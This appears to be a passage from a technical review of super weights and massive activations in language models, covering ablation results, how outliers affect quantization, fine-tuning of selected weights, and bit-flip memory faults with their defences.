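| Model | What was removed | Search method | Result | Was one component enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | one weight | activation spikes | collapse | yes |
| Llama 3 8B | one feed-forward sublayer | skipping each sublayer | collapse | yes |
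| Llama 3.1 8B | one attention head | tests of attention heads | near zero on GSM8K, chance on MMLU | yes |
| Llama-3.2-1B | four outputs | response to noise | collapse | no |
| Mistral 7B | one weight | activation spikes | collapse | yes |
| OLMo-1B | two weights | activation spikes | collapse | not reported |
| Phi-3 mini | six weights | activation spikes | collapse | not reported |
| Phi-4 | massive activations | activation size | little change | none found |
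| Gemma 7B | three outputs | response to noise | collapse | not reported |
| Gemma 2 9B | massive activations | activation size | little change | none found |
| Qwen2.5-72B | three outputs | response to noise | collapse | not reported |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | three weights | spikes within experts | incoherent text | not reported |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | one expert | size of expert outputs | loss of 5 points | no |
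| OLMoE | one expert | output size, adjusted for scale | no clear change | no |
| gpt-oss-20b | two experts | size of expert outputs | no loss | no |
| Mamba-130m | outlier channels | activation size | zero on LAMBADA | not reported |

All the cases where removing one component is enough to collapse the model come from Llama and Mistral, which share nearly the same design. Researchers have also searched these models most thoroughly. For most of the others, no one has run the small experiment of removing the same components individually.

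Nobody appears to have searched for single critical weights in DeepSeek-V4, in large models with gated attention such as Qwen3-Next, in diffusion models, in Mamba, or in hybrids that mix attention with a Mamba-like mechanism. Cornerstone sublayers have had even less coverage, since Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi tested three models and later studies mostly removed whole layers. Outsiders can't edit the weights of closed commercial models, and the developers don't seem to have published any removal tests.

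## Compressing, fine-tuning and corrupting a model that has super weights

A model's weights can change in normal use, although nobody sets a super weight to zero. Storing the model at lower precision changes them, as do further training and memory faults.

### How one outlier widens the rounding step

Quantization stores each number as one of a limited set of levels. With N bits there are 2ᴺ levels, so 4 bits give 16. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, spaces the levels evenly between the smallest and largest numbers in a group and moves every number to the nearest level. The distance between levels is

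step = (largest − smallest) / (2ᴺ − 1)

(Yu and colleagues print 2ᴺ⁻¹ − 1 in the denominator, which would use only half of the levels and may be a misprint.)

When a row of five numbers that includes 7.00 is quantized to 4 bits, the step is 7.5/15 = 0.5. Without the 7.00, the step is 0.9/15 = 0.06.

| Original | Rounded together | Rounded with 7.00 held out |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
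| −0.13 | 0.00 | −0.14 |
| 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 (restored) |

The outlier is preserved either way, but the other numbers lose precision. The values −0.13 and 0.08 become identical, and 12 of the 16 levels go unused.

The last column uses Yu and colleagues' method for activations, which replaces the massive activation with the median, rounds everything, and then restores the original value in 16 bits. They tested it with 8-bit weights and activations and compared it with SmoothQuant. SmoothQuant divides each activation channel by a factor and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor, which makes the activations easier to round without changing the layer's output. It needs sample text to choose the factors. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

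| Model | Unquantized | Plain rounding | Outlier held out | SmoothQuant | Share of the loss recovered by holding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 5.68 | 5.83 | 5.74 | 5.71 | 60% |
| Llama 13B | 5.09 | 5.20 | 5.15 | 5.13 | 45% |
| Llama 30B | 4.10 | 4.32 | 4.22 | 4.20 | 45% |
| OLMo-1B | 10.12 | 10.79 | 10.23 | – | 84% |
| OLMo-7B | 7.51 | 8.70 | 7.80 | – | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.25 | 5.32 | 5.31 | – | 14% |
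| Llama 2 7B | 5.47 | 5.58 | 5.57 | – | 9% |

The paper gives higher percentages for the first three models (75% for Llama 7B) because it measures the gain as a share of SmoothQuant's improvement rather than of the whole loss. Holding out the outlier gains only 0.01 for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. Yu and colleagues suspect that Mistral's learned normalization scales already shrink the massive activation before it reaches the next sublayer.

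The test was also fairly easy because each token had its own rounding step, so a massive activation at the first token widens the step only for that token.

### Protecting the super weight in 4 bits

In quantization, the weights in a block usually share one step size. An outlier therefore affects 63 other weights in an 8 × 8 block and 4,095 in a 64 × 64 block. Small blocks take more storage, since a 16-bit step size adds 0.25 bits per weight with 8 × 8 blocks and 0.004 with 64 × 64 blocks. With plain 4-bit rounding, Llama-7B averaged 69.6% on the seven tests with the small blocks and 66.2% with the large ones, compared with 70.1% unquantized.

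To make large blocks usable, Yu and colleagues clipped all outlier weights, rounded, and then restored only the super weight. As block size grew, accuracy fell more slowly than with plain rounding. They describe the method as data-free, but they used 500 text samples to choose the clipping threshold.

Two earlier methods protect super weights without being designed to. AWQ multiplies important columns of a weight matrix by a factor before rounding and compensates elsewhere, which reduces the relative error in those columns as long as the rounding step doesn't widen. In Llama-7B, it scaled up the super weight twelvefold. SqueezeLLM keeps the top 0.05% of outlier weights in 16 bits, and Yu and colleagues found that these always included the super weights. That is millions of weights in a 7B model, so it is hard to tell how much the super weight alone contributes. Tsigkounakis, Zhang and colleagues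 (2026), in *Quantization of Large Models with Weight Outliers and Sparsity*, likewise store outlier rows separately and add a low-rank correction for the remaining error.

*Float8@2bits* (Putzky, Genzel and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that super weights need protection. The researchers compressed Llama 2 7B to about 4 bits per weight, using 8-bit integers shrunk by a lossless code. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to 22.10, but only to 5.56 when they kept the matrices containing super weights at 8 bits. In Llama 2 13B, protecting the matrices found with the usual search threshold of 50 lowered perplexity only from 9.55 to 7.82. A threshold of 10 lowered it to 4.96, close to the original 4.88, so the usual threshold had missed at least one matrix that needed protection.

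The unprotected 7B model had much lower perplexity at 3 bits (5.99) than at 4, so coarse rounding can't be the whole explanation. The method caps weights at 127 steps. At 4 bits the steps are finer, so the cap is lower and probably shrinks the super weight. With an 8-bit floating-point format, which covers a wider range, protection improved perplexity only from 5.62 to 5.57.

*Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (Ren, Paria and colleagues, 2026) protects whole columns of weights by storing them in 16 bits. It builds on SeedLM, which regenerates each block of eight weights from a short random seed and a few coefficients. SeedLM reproduces a super weight reasonably well but adds errors to the near-zero weights in the same block, and the large activation magnifies those errors. One column caused 30% of SeedLM's extra loss on Llama 2 7B. Storing four columns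 in 16 bits adds only 0.00003 bits per weight.

Their selection rule may be as useful as the compression. It picks out columns whose largest weight is at least 1,000 times the column's median. This rule alone found the known super weights of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B without running the models. Ranking weights by size across a whole model is much less reliable. Nobody seems to have tried the column rule on the five models from which Subramanian and colleagues removed only the largest weights.

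### When all tokens share one step

Hardware can run faster if the rounding step for activations is fixed in advance and shared by every token, but then one massive activation spoils the rounding of the whole text. In *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared plain rounding with three remedies, using 4 bits for weights, activations, and stored keys and values. These are the perplexities on Wikipedia text.

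| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized | 5.47 | 3.32 | 5.32 |
| Plain rounding | 5,860 | 1,353 | 135,012 |
| Rotation | 425 | 9.64 | 55.9 |
| Prefix tokens | 6.21 | 4.38 | 5.89 |
| Stored vectors | 6.31 | 4.83 | 6.12 |

Rotation mixes the channels so that no single one stands out. This helps, but a massive value can be so large that it still causes trouble after being spread across the channels. In the earlier invented example, one unit had a value of 500 and the other 11,007 had values of 0.1. Rotation would spread the 500 into values of about 4.8, which are still 48 times the ordinary size. If the 4-bit steps are large enough to cover values of 4.8, an ordinary 0.1 rounds to zero.

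The prefix method puts a few fixed tokens, with precomputed keys and values, in front of every text. The massive activations then form in those tokens instead of in the text. Chen, Lee and colleagues keep the massive activations from forming at all. They store the sink tokens' average key and value vectors. While the model runs, they zero the sink tokens just before the down-projection that would create the spike, insert the stored vectors in later layers, and put back an average stream vector near the end. This works because massive activations barely depend on the text. The stored vectors take less than 1 MB for Llama 2 7B, and the procedure adds about 5% to the running time. It is slightly less accurate than the prefix method on these three models, but it also works on image models, which have no fixed vocabulary of tokens to use as a prefix.

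Newer 4-bit formats also limit the damage. MXFP4, for example, gives every group of 32 values its own scale, so an outlier affects only its group. Rotating a whole matrix would spread the outlier across all the groups, and *OCGQuant* (2026) cites evidence that such rotations can lower accuracy in NVFP4, a related format. *DuQuant++* (2026) therefore rotates only within each group, while *OCGQuant* changes which channels are grouped together. These methods are unnecessary for a model trained without outliers (see "Design choices that strengthen or prevent them").

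### Training only the important weights

If a few weights matter so much, training only those could be an efficient way to adapt a model. Subramanian and colleagues tried this with OLMo-1B, training it for three passes over 2,251 ARC-Easy training questions with all other weights frozen.

| What they trained | Numbers trained | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65% |
| 100 selected weights | 100 | 25.30% |
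| 4,096 selected weights | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| The 4,096 and their neighbours | about 36,864 | 25.59% |
| 4,096 random weights in the down-projections | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| Low-rank update to the attention matrices | 2.1 million | 66.88% |
| Low-rank update to the down-projections | 1.3 million | 68.77% |

Training the selected weights reduced the model to chance accuracy. The same happened in OLMo-7B, where accuracy fell from 73.3% to about 26%. Training random weights in the same matrices did no harm, so neither the small number of trained weights nor the choice of matrix explains the collapse.

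A low-rank update, as in LoRA, leaves the weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

new matrix = W + (α/r) × B A

If W has m rows and n columns, B is m × r and A is r × n. The rank r is small (8 here), and α is a fixed scaling constant. Each of OLMo-1B's down-projections has 2,048 rows and 8,192 columns, or 16.8 million weights, but B and A together contain only 8 × (2,048 + 8,192) = 81,920 numbers.

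With r = 1, let B be the column (1, 2) and A the row (3, 4). Their product has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). If training changes the 2 to a 3, the second row becomes (9, 12). Changing one trained number therefore changes a whole row or column.

Subramanian and colleagues think this coordination is why low-rank updates succeed. When only isolated weights can change, the rest of their row and column can't adjust to them. They add that a super weight has a large activation and so a large gradient, which could produce large updates and still larger gradients. They also show that training k of N weights covers, on average, k/N of a randomly oriented set of useful directions. For 8,192 weights in OLMo-1B, this is about six in a million. But they acknowledge that this can't explain why random weights worked and the selected ones didn't, because the fraction is the same for any choice of k weights.

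The feedback argument doesn't fit well with the optimizer used, a version of Adam, which changes all the weights by similar amounts. A simpler explanation is that similar changes have very different effects on the output. The selected weights changed by about 8% on average, or roughly 0.017. That alters the output by 0.0017 when the weight multiplies a unit with a value of 0.1, but by 8.5 when the unit's value is 500. In one run with neighbours included, the training loss rose from 2 to 202, which looks like unstable training. Repeating the experiment with a much lower learning rate would test this explanation.

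The paper's own measurements give little support to the idea that these weights are especially sensitive. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the theory predicts that the loss should curve about 100 times more sharply around super weights than around random ones. The measured ratio averaged 2.48, but its median was 0.86, so the typical candidate super weight was no more sensitive than a random weight.

### Which weights did they train?

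The paper is inconsistent about how the weights were selected. Its methods section and results table describe a ranking by size, but according to its limitations section, the training experiments used the coordinates found from activation spikes. Neither Yu and colleagues' directory nor the paper's own consistency test, which found at most 58 spiking positions, could have supplied 100 such coordinates, let alone 8,192.

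Thousands of weights can't all be super weights in the original sense, since Llama-7B performed almost as well after Yu and colleagues removed 7,000 large ones. The selected weights were probably mostly large but dispensable, with at most a few real super weights among them.

It is also unclear whether the real super weights caused the collapse. The largest change to any selected weight was 31%, and halving or tripling Llama-7B's super weight barely changed its accuracy. OLMo may be more sensitive to such changes, or the damage may come from other weights fed by the same large units. Training only the two listed weights, and then only the other 98, would distinguish these possibilities.

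The random control also needs repeating, because it comes from one model and one random seed. Its gain of 3.5 points over the untrained model is smaller than an unexplained difference between two of the paper's tables. The low-rank update to the attention matrices scored 66.88% in one table but averaged 62.90% over ten seeds in the other. For OLMo-7B the two figures are 77.3% and 66.05%, and the second is below the untrained model's score. This variation is too small to explain the fall to 25%, but it makes the ranking of the methods that worked uncertain.

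Subramanian and colleagues also conclude that low-rank training needs no special protection for super weights. They tested this by freezing the parts of the attention updates whose row and column numbers matched the selected weights. In OLMo-7B, each of the ten seeds gave exactly the same predictions with and without freezing, which is surprising if thousands of trained numbers really were frozen. The successful low-rank update to the down-projections is better evidence, because it could change the super weights and did no harm.

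### When memory changes a weight

Computer memory stores a weight as a string of bits, and hardware faults can flip one from 0 to 1 or back. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) lists radiation, voltage noise and ageing components among the causes. Security researchers have shown that deliberate interference with memory can also flip bits. Some bits affect the weight's value more than others, just as the first digit of a price matters more than the last. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) finds a similar pattern in accidental calculation errors, with those in the highest-order bits doing the most harm.

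A single random error has about a one in seven billion chance of hitting the super weight of Llama-7B, but an error can also make a model fail by making an ordinary weight too large. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, ran 500 trials with random errors in OPT-125M, a small older model. Perplexity usually stayed near normal, but it exceeded 100 in 26 trials and reached 6,442 in the worst. In the severe cases they traced, one changed bit was enough to reproduce the failure, and the affected weight multiplied an outlier channel. The error in the output is the error in the weight times the activation, and the same arithmetic makes a super weight important.

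The damage varies between models and can carry over to other models built from the same weights. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) found that errors harmful to a language model also cut the accuracy of image-and-text models based on it by at least half in the cases it tested.

The most general protection is memory with error-correcting codes, which store extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair small errors. Software can also check the calculations, for example by confirming that the sum of a layer's outputs matches a total calculated from previously stored sums of its weights. Checking every layer is slow, but *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports that checking selected layers recovers most of the lost accuracy with a fraction of the overhead.

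Liu and Chen instead rotate the activations and apply the opposite rotation to the weights. The layer computes the same result, but the rotation spreads each large activation over many channels, so no single weight multiplies all of it. They saw no catastrophic failures in 1,000 trials with random errors on the models they tested. The rotation adds less than 1% to storage, 5 to 14% to the time for reading a prompt and up to 10% to the time for writing each token. It covers only the main weight matrices, not the embeddings, the normalization scales or the step sizes used in quantization.

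Ren and colleagues argue that their compression method makes tampering easier to notice, because a corrupted seed changes several weights at once. They did not test detection, however, and an unnoticed error could do more damage. A quick safeguard for super weights would be to compare the few known values with a stored copy whenever the model loads. This would not catch errors in other weights, including ones that multiply an outlier channel.
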